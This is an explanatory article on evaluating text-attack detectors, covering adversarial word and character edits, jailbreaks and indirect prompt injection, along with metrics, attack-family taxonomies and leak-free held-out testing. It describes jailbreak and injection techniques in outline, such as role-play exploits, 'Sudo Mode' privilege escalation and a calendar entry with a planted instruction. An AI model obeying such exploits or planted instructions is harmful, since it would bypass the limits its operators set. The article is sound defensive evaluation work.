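# Evaluating text attack detectors: held-out attack families, macro-F1 and precision-recall trade-offs

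## What an attack detector does and how its errors are counted

An attack detector is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. It labels each text as an attack or as benign. Companies place detectors in front of other systems, such as a chatbot or a filter that removes abusive comments, to stop hostile texts before they do damage. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) traces attacks on text classifiers back nearly twenty years, to spammers who had learned to evade spam filters. Developers measure how well a detector works by running it on texts whose correct labels they already know and counting the mistakes.

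### Three detection tasks

Some detectors look for text that someone has altered to fool another classifier. In a harmless example from Asthana and colleagues, a program that rates film reviews labelled the sentence "the acting is amateurish" as negative, with 63.7% confidence. An attack algorithm then changed one letter, to "amateirish", which a human reader would hardly notice, and the program labelled the sentence as positive, with 82.1% confidence. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally. An attacker starts from a text x and makes a text x′ that is close to x in meaning but receives a different label from the victim classifier f, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). The detector should output 1 for x′ and 0 for an unaltered text.

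Other detectors look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that a chatbot's own user enters to try to get around the limits on what it will produce. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak prompt into an exploit, the wording that gets past the restriction, and a payload, the request that the restriction would otherwise block. Suppose a bookshop has told its chatbot never to give away endings. A customer asks the chatbot to play a narrator who follows no rules, and then asks who the murderer is. The role-play is the exploit and the question is the payload.

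The hostile text in an injected instruction comes from a third party. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this indirect prompt injection. The attacker controls a resource that the AI system consults, rather than typing into the system directly. For example, an AI agent that manages someone's diary reads calendar entries that other people wrote, and an entry for a team lunch could contain a line telling any assistant that reads it to reply only in capital letters. A detector for this task screens whatever the agent's tools return (emails, web pages, database records) before the agent acts on it.

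Each of these tasks requires someone to decide which test texts are attacks, which can be difficult. Asthana and colleagues count a text as an attack if an algorithm altered it and thereby flipped the victim's label. One of their algorithms replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which flipped the label by changing the meaning of the sentence. When they asked people to rate 5,581 altered texts, only 67.6% were judged to have kept their original sentiment or toxicity. Piet and colleagues wanted jailbreaks that work with any payload, and after filtering and relabelling an existing collection by hand, they kept about 900 of its 2,674 distinct prompts. They also found 54 jailbreaks in a collection of ordinary chats that they had meant to use as benign data. If they had left those in, each one that a detector caught would have been counted as a false positive.

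The label also doesn't measure harm. A jailbreak prompt that fails against the chatbot still counts as an attack in the test. Even labels meant to capture harm can be unreliable. A manual audit in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that those in HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two jailbreak test sets, did not reliably track actionable harm. The researchers therefore interpret their detection rates as measuring attack prompts found, not harmful outputs prevented.

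### Detecting an attack and naming it

A detector answers yes or no. An attack labeller has a longer list of answers: it names the attack family that produced a text, if any, where a family is a group of attacks built in a similar enough way that seeing one helps a detector catch the others. Asthana and colleagues set both tasks on the same data, with individual attack algorithms as the names to choose from. For attacks on one widely used language model, RoBERTa, their best detector on each of six datasets scored between 90.5% and 97.3%. Their best labeller, choosing among eleven algorithms and "clean", scored between 56.7% and 80.4%. (The scores are balanced accuracies: the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes.)

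Those ranges don't mean that the labellers were poor, because random guessing would score only about 8% on the labelling task, compared with 50% on the detection task. A labeller also makes an error if it confuses two word-swapping algorithms, while a detector only has to flag the text, whichever algorithm altered it. A score on one task therefore can't be used in place of a score on the other.

### From a score to a decision

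Most detectors first give each text a score, often between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the text looks more like an attack. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold never removes a flag and may add some, so the detector can catch more attacks but can also raise more false alarms.

Detectors compute their scores in different ways. RTD-Guard, built by Zhu and colleagues, needs no examples of attacks. It finds the words that look most like substitutions, masks them, and runs the victim classifier on the text before and after masking. The score is the square of the change in the classifier's confidence. That change should be large if the masked words carried an attack and very small if the text is a normal review. It is more common to train a model on labelled texts, as Shire and Kim (2026) did for prompt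 injection in *PIDS-Bench*.

Training a detector this way requires three separate sets of texts. The model learns from the training data. Its developers use the validation data to make the remaining choices, including the threshold. They keep the test data for the end, because a detector tuned to particular texts will score better on those texts than on new ones. Shire and Kim split 35,000 texts into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for validation and 3,918 for testing. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002, chose the one with the best F1 on the validation data, and did not change it afterwards. F1 combines precision and recall, both explained below, into one number.

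Across five training runs that differed only in random seed, the strongest model's best thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, although its test performance hardly changed. A score of 0.5 from such a model evidently doesn't mean a 50% probability of attack, and a threshold that works for one trained copy may not work for another.

Developers can also set the threshold by capping false alarms. *PVDetector* (2026) sets it so that at most 1% of 100 benign queries are flagged, then measures errors on the remaining texts. That cap allows only one false alarm, so a single odd text can shift the threshold noticeably. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) sets the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on the same benign texts it uses for the evaluation. Liu acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because in real use an operator has to fix the threshold before the texts arrive.

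### An invented example

This example and its counts are invented. A website filters readers' comments, and some readers alter their comments to get past the filter. The site's developers have built a detector for altered comments and test it on 10,000 comments, of which 9,000 are benign and 1,000 are attacks from three families. Character edits misspell words, word substitutions swap words for near-synonyms, and paraphrases reword the whole sentence. Zhu and colleagues use the same three levels to describe how people alter text. The training data contained character edits and word substitutions but no paraphrases.

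| Kind of text (invented data) | In the training data? | Texts in the test | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Yes | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| Character edits | Yes | 700 | 686 | 14 |
| Word substitutions | Yes | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Paraphrases | No | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| All texts | | 10,000 | 956 | 9,044 |

For a detector with two answers, every result falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. Adding up the three attack families gives this one:

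| Invented data | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 866 true positives | 134 false negatives |
| Benign | 90 false positives | 8,910 true negatives |

A false negative is a missed attack and a false positive is a false alarm. Four standard measures come from these cells, and they differ mainly in what goes below the line:

- Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly: (866 + 8,910) / 10,000 = 0.978.
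- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks: 866 / 956 = 0.906.
- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 866 / 1,000 = 0.866.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that the detector flags: 90 / 9,000 = 0.01.

Recall has a second name, the true-positive rate, and some researchers report its complement, the false-negative rate, which is 0.134 here.

Accuracy is the easiest of the four measures to misread because of class imbalance, which means that one class is much larger than the other. A program that labelled every comment as benign would catch no attacks but have an accuracy of 0.90 on the invented test. Chen, in *Evaluation Criteria (for binary classification)*, makes the same point with an 80:20 split, where always choosing the more common label gives 80% accuracy. Google's machine-learning course advises against using accuracy on imbalanced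 data. The proportion of attacks also varies widely between tests. About one prompt in six is an attack in the data of Piet and colleagues, compared with two texts in three in one of the benchmarks Liu used. Most prompts in real traffic are benign, according to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026).

A detector's precision and recall need to be considered together. Shire and Kim included a simple detector made of hand-written keyword rules, which had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.035 on their main test. It raised no false alarms because it flagged very few texts, and it missed about 2,000 of the 2,070 attacks. Moving the threshold usually improves one measure and worsens the other.

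Shire and Kim also ran the keyword rules on 1,472 hard negatives, which are benign texts that resemble attacks, such as questions about how prompt injection works. The rules flagged 337 of them (23%), even though they had perfect precision on the earlier test, where they flagged no benign texts. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless you know which benign texts were used to measure it.

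The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per tool output or per task. Liu replayed the tool calls of an AI agent with no attack present, and a detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs. Because a task usually involves several tool calls and a single flag is enough to block it, these false alarms would have blocked 69.1% of tasks. Raising the detection threshold can't remove some false alarms. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the harmless message "Password updated." a score of 1.00.

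### What the four numbers leave out

The invented detector's scores look respectable. It classifies nearly 98% of comments correctly, 90% of its flags are correct, it finds close to 87% of attacks, and it wrongly flags 1% of benign comments.

The detector also misses 80 of the 100 paraphrases. Family recall, the share of one family's attacks that the detector flags, is 0.98 for character edits, 0.80 for word substitutions and 0.20 for paraphrases. None of the four numbers shows this difference. Paraphrases make up only 1% of the test, so catching all of them instead of none would raise accuracy only from 0.976 to 0.986 and precision only from 0.904 to 0.913. Recall would rise more, from 0.846 to 0.946, but an overall recall of 0.866 doesn't show which families the missed attacks belong to.

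A second invented detector catches every paraphrase and every word substitution, but only 566 of the 700 character edits, and it flags the same 90 benign comments. Its confusion matrix and all four measures are the same as the first detector's. But on a site where attackers had switched to paraphrasing, the first would catch a fifth of the attacks and the second would catch nearly all of them, if the test results hold there.

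The same thing can happen with benign prompts. The strongest detector Shire and Kim trained had an F1 above 0.98 on their main test but flagged about a third of the security-related benign prompts they had gathered from public collections.

The developers of the invented detector could have found its weakness by counting errors separately for each attack family, because their test happened to include paraphrases. If the test had contained only the two attack families in the training data, there would have been no paraphrases to miss. Recall would have been 846 out of 900, or 0.94, and the detector would have seemed better only because the test was easier. Evaluators therefore need to decide which attacks a test should contain and which numbers to report.

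## What counts as an attack family

The result of a test on unseen attacks depends on what the evaluators count as unseen. Suppose a detector has trained on comments with swapped letters. It has probably already learned most of what it needs to catch comments with missing letters, even though these could be called a new attack. What it learned about odd spellings won't help much with paraphrases. Evaluators therefore work with attack families rather than single attacks.

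Attack families are defined by how the text is built, because the text is usually the detector's only input. The writer, the program that produced the text and the attacker's goal matter only if they affect the wording.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a toolkit that assembles attacks on language models from four interchangeable parts:

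- The goal function decides whether the attack has worked. Against a program that rates film reviews, the goal might be any change of label, or a change to one particular label.
- The constraints rule out altered texts that stray too far from the source text, for example by capping the number of changed words.
- The transformation produces candidate alterations, such as replacing a word with a synonym or a letter with one that looks the same.
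- The search method chooses which candidates to try on the victim classifier, until one of them meets the goal.

In one example, the TextFooler attack changes "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor". The victim classifier labelled the first sentence positive with 99% confidence and the second negative with 100% confidence. The transformation was a synonym swap, the goal was to change the label, and the constraints required the new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech. The search method ranked the words by their importance to the classifier and tried replacing them in that order. A detector receives only the finished sentence, which doesn't show how many replacements the attack tried.

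The transformation therefore most directly affects what a detector can learn and is the natural basis for grouping altered texts. Constraints also matter somewhat, since a cap on changed words leaves fewer traces in each text.

Many attacks with different names share a transformation. Of the 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt, six swap words using the same kind of synonym table, though they use three different search methods. If an evaluator held out one of these six and trained a detector on the other 15 attacks, the training data would still include five attacks that use the same kind of word swap.

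### Construction, delivery, goal and search method

Morris and colleagues designed their scheme for programs that alter an existing text, but an injected instruction can be written from scratch. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) propose PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts injection attacks only by construction (how the injected text is built). They deliberately leave out delivery (how the text reaches the model), goal (what kind of thing it asks for) and search method (how the attacker found the wording).

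The calendar entry from the previous section tells any assistant to reply only in capital letters. Putting the same line in an email changes the delivery, making it ask for a summary of someone's diary changes the goal, and having a program choose the wording instead of a person changes the search method. The construction changes only when the line works differently, for example by looking like a notice from the calendar software instead of a colleague's remark.

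The PIAtlas and TextAttack schemes both include goal and search method. Construction in PIAtlas roughly corresponds to transformation in TextAttack, but it describes a property of the finished text rather than an operation on a source text. Delivery has no counterpart in TextAttack, which passes its text directly to the victim model.

PIAtlas sorts attacks into six classes, which are divided into 34 techniques and then into 131 sub-techniques. Each class corresponds to something an attacker can vary while asking for the same thing: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason given for complying, the situation described and the form of response demanded. Nonsense strings found by optimisation programs go under legibility because of how they look, whichever program found them. This suits a detector that relies on wording, since similar strings provide similar evidence.

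### Named attacks, datasets, templates and topics

The attack labels that come with a dataset don't necessarily correspond to families. An attack's name usually refers to an algorithm or to the paper that introduced it, and several names can belong to one family, as with the six word-swapping attacks.

A dataset often combines several attack families, and its texts may share a house style. Damianakis and Psounis measured this with 4,663 attack templates, mostly from separate benchmarks. They used a language model to turn each template into a list of numbers, then sorted the lists into ten clusters without using labels. Two templates built with the same set of techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time when they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time when they came from different ones. The rate for random pairs was 15%. A detector trained on a single benchmark could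 easily pick up that benchmark's wording in the same way, though the clustering itself isn't a detector. Holding out a whole dataset is still useful, but it tests for new constructions, new topics and new style together.

A template is a piece of fixed wording with a slot for the request. One family can contain thousands of templates, and one template can produce thousands of texts. The topic is what the text is about. In the invented comment filter, a misspelled insult about a football team and one about a politician have different topics but belong to the same family, character edits.

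Damianakis and Psounis clustered templates from several benchmarks, including 2,000 from ASB. The ASB templates fell into three clusters that contained the same 400 tool names and differed only in the techniques in the surrounding text. Holding out 100 of the tool names would test a detector on new vocabulary, but the training data would already contain every construction in the test.

### Three hard cases

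Two toolkits can contain the same attack. TextAttack and OpenAttack, for example, both include TextBugger, which misspells words. Asthana and colleagues merged the two versions into one class for their attack labeller. The versions may not produce identical texts because, as Morris and colleagues point out, papers often leave out small details needed to rebuild an attack. But both misspell words, so they belong in one family, and an evaluator who holds out one should hold out both.

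Two attacks can also share a transformation but search differently. TextFooler tries replacing the most important words first, while an attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates many candidate texts over several rounds. Both attacks choose replacement words in the same way, so a detector that has learned to spot unusual synonyms has a good chance of detecting both. They also belong in one family, even though an attack labeller might be asked to tell them apart. Their different search methods and constraints could still affect how many words each attack changes, which is a reason to report recall for each attack as well as for the family.

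The third case, a text that combines several constructions, is harder. Some combinations cause no trouble. TextBugger, for example, inserts, deletes, swaps and substitutes characters, which all count as character edits. But a comment could contain both a misspelling and a paraphrase. If an evaluator holds out paraphrases but leaves this comment in the training data, the detector has trained on a paraphrase. If the comment is in the test set, the detector may catch it because of the misspelling, and the evaluator would wrongly credit the detector with catching a paraphrase. The safest approach is to remove every text with the held-out construction from training and report results for mixed texts separately.

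Holding out a class of attacks becomes impractical when nearly every attack belongs to it. The median template that Damianakis and Psounis labelled combines two classes and three techniques, and 99.2% of the templates belong to the class for manipulating the instruction itself. Holding out that class would leave fewer than 40 of the 4,663 templates for training. Treating each combination of labels as its own family doesn't work either, because the 631 combinations average about seven templates each. An evaluator could instead hold out the rarer classes, such as obfuscation, which appears in 5.4% of the templates.

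### How coarse the groups should be

Grouping attacks by how they are constructed relies on a guess about what a detector will learn, and that guess can be wrong. Morris and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on texts altered by DeepWordBug, an attack that edits characters. The classifier's accuracy under DeepWordBug attacks rose from 23% to 45%, but its accuracy under Pruthi, another character-editing attack, went from 59% to 58%. Training on TextFooler, which swaps whole words, raised accuracy under DeepWordBug attacks to 40%. The experiment measured a classifier's resistance to attacks rather than detection, and Pruthi had done less damage to begin with. The results are still a good reason to test groupings experimentally.

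In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran such a check for jailbreaks. They had noticed that the probabilities a chatbot assigns to the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of its reply differ when the prompt is a jailbreak. Their detector feeds these probabilities to a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, which labels the prompt as attack or benign.

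They used five attacks on Vicuna, an open chatbot model, and sorted them into three types by how an attacker generates the text. GCG and an attack they call Adaptive went into the gradient-based type. GCG uses the model's internal gradients to find a string of characters, mostly unreadable, which it adds to a request. PAIR and PAP use a language model to write or rephrase the prompt. AutoDAN, the only member of its type, uses a genetic algorithm to produce a readable opening passage. The main training sets held about 200 texts each for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The researchers trained the detector on one or two attacks at a time and measured its recall on all five:

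| Attack in the test | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR | Trained on GCG and PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.00% | 0.00% | 34.00% | 99.00% |
| Adaptive | 70.88% | 0.00% | 46.20% | 92.41% |
| PAIR | 5.33% | 0.00% | 82.67% | 70.67% |
| PAP | 36.00% | 2.53% | 84.00% | 68.00% |
| AutoDAN | 0.00% | 98.50% | 13.25% | 2.25% |

A detector trained only on GCG caught 71% of Adaptive attacks, and one trained only on PAIR caught 84% of PAP attacks. A detector trained only on AutoDAN caught less than 3% of any other attack. A detector trained on both GCG and PAIR, which cover two of the three types, missed 98% of AutoDAN attacks. Candogan and colleagues conclude that the detector needs examples of the right type of attack, though not of the exact attack.

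The numbers are less tidy than that conclusion. A detector trained on PAIR caught 46% of Adaptive attacks, which are of another type, and transfer between PAIR and GCG was much stronger in one direction (34%) than in the other (5%). The PAP test set elsewhere in the study has only 25 texts, so one text is worth four percentage points. (The 2.53% in the table can't be a share of 25 texts, so either that run used a different set or the figure is a misprint.)

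The researchers also don't report false-positive rates for these runs. When they trained the detector on all attack types, it flagged about 12% of benign prompts on Vicuna. If the detector trained on PAIR had a similar false-positive rate, its 13% recall on AutoDAN would be hardly better than flagging prompts at random.

The three types also group attacks by search method, a criterion PIAtlas leaves out. This grouping probably worked here because each way of generating jailbreaks tends to produce its own kind of text: unreadable strings, rephrased requests or long readable openings. The detector also uses the chatbot's response, so a detector that uses wording could need different groups.

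Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, used much finer groups. They combined 1,483 jailbreaks with 13,735 ordinary prompts from existing collections, and created variants by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by replacing words with synonyms. They sorted the jailbreaks into patterns by the strategy in the prompt, such as asking the chatbot to play a character. Similar patterns belong to a broader type. For example, the Privilege Escalation type contains three patterns in which the prompt tells the chatbot it has special powers or permissions.

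Only a small part of the data had pattern labels, so the researchers trained classifiers to label the rest. These classifiers were over 80% accurate. The researchers then held out each of the five patterns that had enough examples, one at a time, and trained BERT, a small language model, on everything else.

| Held-out pattern | Broader type | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Superior Model | Privilege Escalation | 1.00 |
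| Sudo Mode | Privilege Escalation | 1.00 |
| Simulate Jailbreaking | Privilege Escalation | 0.96 |
| Character Role Play | Pretending | 0.96 |
| Ethical Appeal | Ethical Appeal | 0.92 |

With an ordinary random split, where every pattern could appear in training, the same kind of model had a recall of 0.983, so holding out a pattern made little difference. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the near-perfect results for Privilege Escalation to similar prompts that remained in the training data. Whenever they held out one of its three patterns, the other two stayed in. They published identical descriptions for two of these patterns, Superior Model and Simulate Jailbreaking. Ethical Appeal, which they consider the most distinct pattern, is the only one in its category and had the lowest recall.

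That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Simulate Jailbreaking had two related patterns in the training data and did no better than Character Role Play. Ethical Appeal had only ten labelled examples before the classifiers added more. Some of the machine-made labels must be wrong, so a few examples of a held-out pattern could remain in the training data. Holding out all three Privilege Escalation patterns at once would have tested more directly how much the related patterns helped.

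Both experiments tested detectors on attacks missing from training. Recall was at most 3% on other attacks for the AutoDAN detector, but at least 92% on every pattern held out by Hawkins and colleagues. The detectors and data differ too much for the size of the groups to explain the whole gap. But Hawkins and colleagues excluded jailbreaks made of random-looking characters, and the jailbreaks they used share a lot of vocabulary, with "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" among the most common keywords. Compared with unreadable GCG strings, all five of their patterns could count as a single family.

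### A working rule

Evaluators should group together whatever a detector could learn from one another, publish the grouping, and repeat the test with coarser and finer groups.

Evaluators should choose the attack families before they see any held-out results, or they may pick the grouping with the best score. Grouping attacks by how they are constructed is a sensible starting point. If it's unclear whether two attacks are related, it is safer to put them in the same family. Doing so mainly loses some training data if they turn out to be unrelated, whereas separating related attacks leaves one in training while the other is in the test set, which inflates the score.

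Evaluators can then check the groups by training on one attack and testing on another, in both directions, as Candogan and colleagues did. They need to compare the recall with the false-positive rate and decide how much transfer puts two attacks in the same family. Candogan and colleagues highlighted values above 60%, which links GCG with Adaptive and PAIR with PAP. A 40% cut-off would also link PAIR with Adaptive and put every attack except AutoDAN in one family.

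Publishing the grouping means listing which attacks, templates and transformations went into each family, so that others can rerun the test with different groups. The invented comment filter shows why readers need this list. With three families, paraphrases are held out, and the detector catches 20 out of 100. With the same detector and comments, the developers could instead have merged word substitutions and paraphrases into one family called rewording. The detector catches 180 of the 300 comments in that family, a recall of 0.60, and the developers could truthfully say that every family in the test had also appeared in training.

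To test the coarser grouping properly, the invented site's developers would have to retrain the detector without any rewording attacks, so that it learned only from character edits. To test the finer grouping, they could hold out one kind of misspelling, such as missing letters, and leave the other kinds in training.

One objection is that every grouping is partly arbitrary. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies and lists of attack labels and found no two that divided attack construction in the same way. They call their own six classes a heuristic and accept that two of them could reasonably be merged. Even with agreed categories, labels for individual texts can differ. On a sample of 300 records, the labels Damianakis and Psounis generated with a language model matched the first author's with an F1 of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques.

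Repeating the test with fine, medium and coarse groups shows how much the choice of grouping affects the result, though it doesn't make the choice less arbitrary. If held-out recall is about the same at all three levels, the choice matters little. If recall is 0.95 with fine groups and 0.30 with coarse ones, the detector can handle new variants of attacks it knows but misses most attacks built in a new way. The evaluator should then publish both numbers and the groups used for each, because an average would not describe the detector's recall on either kind of attack.

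Holding out a coarser group removes more attacks from training, so recall could fall because the detector had fewer examples. Removing the same number of attacks at random and measuring the drop in recall is a useful control. Very fine groups may contain too few texts to test, and Hawkins and colleagues could use only five of their 15 patterns for this reason. Coarse and fine versions of one taxonomy also divide attacks on the same basis. If the search method leaves strong traces in the text, also grouping attacks by search method could reveal a weakness that no level of a construction-based taxonomy would show.

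## How to hold out a family without leaks

Once evaluators have grouped attacks into families, they can test how well a detector handles a family it has never trained on. Even after they remove that family's attacks from the training data, information about the test can still leak to the detector, for example through another version of the same comment. Such leaks usually make the detector look better at handling new attacks than it is.

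### Leave-one-family-out, step by step

Leave-one-family-out repeats the same test once per family, each time with that family held out:

1. Group the attacks into families, and write the grouping down before training anything.
2. Split the source texts (the originals behind the attacks) into training, validation and test sets, for example 60:20:20. Every attack goes into the same set as its source text, and so does the unaltered source text if the data include it.
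3. Split the benign texts in the same proportions, keeping copies and near-copies together.
4. Pick one family and remove its attacks from the training and validation sets, along with any mixed texts that contain it.
5. Train the detector, choose the threshold on the validation set, and change neither afterwards.
6. Run the detector on the test set. Record its recall on the held-out family and its false-positive rate on the benign texts. Its recall on the other families, using the same source texts, provides a comparison.
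7. Put the family back, remove the next one and train a new detector from scratch. Stop when every family has had a turn.

Each round needs a newly trained detector because the previous round's detector has already trained on the family about to be held out. Evaluators should also run each round more than once. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* trained each of its detectors on three resampled sets of 694 texts. With false positives capped at 5%, a detector based on the language model DeBERTa caught an average of 60% of the attacks in one test. But the standard deviation across the three runs was 37 percentage points, so a single run could have made the detector look much better or worse than its average.

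The held-out results estimate how well a developer's method of building detectors handles a new attack family. The test does not include the detector that developers would normally deploy, which is trained on every family.

### Why the source texts must be new too

A test example from a held-out attack family is only partly new to the detector if the detector saw the same original text in training. The grid below shows four abusive comments from the invented website, each altered in three ways, with paraphrases as the held-out family.

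| Source text (invented data) | Character edits | Word substitutions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | Training | Training | Familiar text, new family |
| Comment 2 | Training | Training | Familiar text, new family |
| Comment 3 | Validation | Validation | Not used |
| Comment 4 | New text, familiar family | New text, familiar family | New text, new family |

Only the bottom right cell tests how the detector will handle a new comment disguised in a new way. The two cells to its left measure how well the detector recognises known kinds of attack in new comments. Results on the paraphrases of comments 1 and 2 mix detection of the new attack with recognition of the comments themselves, because the detector may flag a paraphrase for its subject or for an unusual phrase that it learned from the misspelled versions.

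Suppose that all the comments in the invented site's test came from new source texts. The recall of 0.94 on character edits and word substitutions then belongs in the cells for familiar families, and the recall of 0.20 on paraphrases belongs in the bottom right cell. Now suppose that the developers also paraphrase 100 abusive comments from the training data, and the detector flags 50 of them. If they reported only this result, they would claim a recall of 0.50 on an unseen family. Much of the difference from 0.20 would probably come from training the detector on the original comments.

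Having seen the source texts in training can also lower a detector's score. If the training data contain the unaltered version of a comment, labelled benign, the detector may learn to associate its wording with that label and then miss the paraphrase.

Splitting by both attack family and source text leaves a lot of the data unused. With three families of equal size and a 60:20:20 split of the source texts, each round trains on 40% of the attacks and tests on less than 7%, all from the held-out family. Evaluators with little data can also test on paraphrases of source texts seen in training, as long as they report those results in a separate column.

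### Shared source texts

Attack programs often produce many versions of one text. In TCAB, a dataset that Asthana and colleagues published in 2022, it was not unusual for all twelve attack methods to succeed on the same comment from a news site. If an evaluator assigned those twelve versions to sets at random, each with a 60% chance of going to training, a version in the test set would have only about a 1 in 24,000 chance (0.4 to the power of 11) that none of the other eleven were in the training set.

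If the data include an identifier for each source text, evaluators can check that no identifier appears in more than one set. Without identifiers, they have to search for texts that look alike.

### Near-duplicates and grouped folds

Public datasets contain prompts copied from one another, so the same prompt can appear twice with a few words changed. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes a way to keep such copies together. The study is a company's test of its own product, Gate, which detects prompt injections and jailbreaks.

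Each text is cut into overlapping strings of five characters. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct strings they share divided by the number of distinct strings in the two combined. Texts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more go into the same group. If text A matches B and B matches C, all three go together, even if A and C don't match. Pieces of one long prompt also stay together, although no prompt in this evaluation was long enough to be split.

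Goehausen and Sousa then use the groups in five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, called folds, and scores each fold with a detector trained on the other four. They do this twice, once assigning texts to folds individually and once keeping each group in a single fold. They estimate how much near-duplicates inflated the score by subtracting the grouped run's F1 from the ungrouped run's. Both runs keep the share of attacks roughly equal across folds. An earlier version of the grouped run did not, so the gap in F1 could also have reflected differences in the mix of attacks and benign texts.

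The company's headline result, an F1 of 97.4% at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, comes from the ungrouped run on 12,111 texts from 16 public datasets. Goehausen and Sousa call the grouped run "a diagnostic, not a guarantee", and they don't state in the text how much the two runs' results differ. The grouped result would be a safer headline, but even that run doesn't hold out a family, because attacks of the same family can appear in every fold.

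The similarity check also misses some close copies. "The acting is amateurish" contains 20 five-character strings. Changing one letter to make "amateirish" replaces five of them, so the two versions share 15 of 25 distinct strings, a similarity of 0.6. In general, if no string occurs twice in either version, changing one letter in the middle of a text of n characters gives a similarity of (n − 9)/(n + 1), which is below 0.8 for any text shorter than 49 characters. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that the check can also miss heavily paraphrased, translated or encoded copies, and plan to add comparisons based on meaning. Evaluators who made the attacks themselves should therefore rely on source identifiers, and use a similarity search to find copies that the identifiers don't cover.

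Another of the company's checks can't find leaks. Goehausen and Sousa shuffled the correct labels, scored Gate's existing answers against them and took the chance-level result as evidence of no leak. But the result would be close to chance even if a detector had memorised every test text, because shuffling breaks the link between answers and labels. Training a new detector on shuffled labels would be a more useful check, and their software supports it.

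### Shared templates

A similarity search matches two jailbreaks made from the same template only if the template's fixed wording is much longer than the request inserted into it. For a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, two texts have to share about eight times as many strings as are unique to each, so a template with a 50-character request would need about 400 characters of fixed wording.

A better check is to remove the requests and compare the remaining text. Evaluators can then give each template an identifier and keep all texts that use it in one set, as they do with source texts.

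Attacks from different families can also share a template. Suppose an evaluator holds out encoded requests, but they start with the same role-play opening as some unencoded requests in training. The detector could catch them all by recognising the opening. To check for this, the evaluator can remove the opening from the encoded requests and run the detector again. If recall falls sharply, the detector was mostly recognising the opening.

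### Tuning on the held-out family

A family can be absent from the training data and still influence the detector through the validation set. Many developers use early stopping, ending training when the score on monitored texts stops improving. In the Gate evaluation, training could run for 800 rounds but stopped after 40 rounds without improvement on a monitored 15% of the training data. If the monitored texts included the held-out family, training would stop at a point that suited that family. A threshold chosen on those texts would also favour it.

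*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* avoided leaks by keeping its three outside test sets out of every decision, including feature design. It used only validation data to choose which version of each model to keep and then to set its threshold. Evaluators can check the validation set for leaks by searching it for the held-out family's label. They also need a record of every change made after someone saw a held-out result, since searching the data won't reveal those changes.

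Choosing between detectors on held-out results is a form of tuning. Suppose five detectors each have a true recall of 0.20 on paraphrases, and the invented site's developers test them all on 100 paraphrases. If the detectors' errors were independent, the highest measured recall would average about 0.25 by chance alone. The developers would need new paraphrases to measure the chosen detector's recall fairly.

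Goehausen and Sousa are inconsistent about how they chose their threshold. In one passage they say they chose it on the same predictions that produce the headline score, and in another they say it came from separate validation data. If they reused the predictions, F1 would probably change very little, because they apply one global rule to more than 12,000 texts. But the reported false-positive rate of 1.0% would be partly a result of the selection rule, which required a rate of at most 1%.

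### Formatting found only in attacks

The software that generates an attack may leave marks in the text that are unrelated to the attack itself. One abusive comment printed by Asthana and colleagues begins with "YOu" and ends with "YOU!". Attacks from the TextAttack toolkit kept these capitals unless they were altering the word itself. One attack from the OpenAttack toolkit changed them to "You" and "you", and another put a space before a comma.

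One sample doesn't show how common such marks are. But some detectors in the study used counts of capital letters, punctuation marks and repeated spaces as inputs, so they could have learned to recognise a toolkit's formatting. Holding out a family would not remove this leak if the same toolkit also produced attacks in the training families.

To check whether the attack toolkit leaves formatting marks that distinguish attacks from benign texts, evaluators can train a simple classifier on formatting alone, such as length, capitals and spacing. If the classifier separates the two well, evaluators should pass the benign texts through the same toolkit without altering any words, so that both classes carry the same marks.

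To check whether a detector relies on length, Goehausen and Sousa measure the correlation between a text's length and its score, and treat anything stronger than 0.3 as a warning. They repeat this within each dataset because opposite correlations can cancel out when the datasets are pooled. A strong correlation can also occur without a leak, since some jailbreaks need a long opening to work. Evaluators can find out which explanation is right by adding long benign texts and short attacks to the test.

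### TCAB as a worked case

Asthana and colleagues split the TCAB dataset 60:20:20 and put all versions of a source text in the same set. However, the attack methods in the test set also appear in training, so the test covers only the "new text, familiar family" cells of the grid. TCAB contains 1,504,607 attacks and 909,987 unaltered texts. The attacks come from twelve methods aimed at three victim classifiers, and the source texts come from six datasets, three about sentiment and three about abuse.

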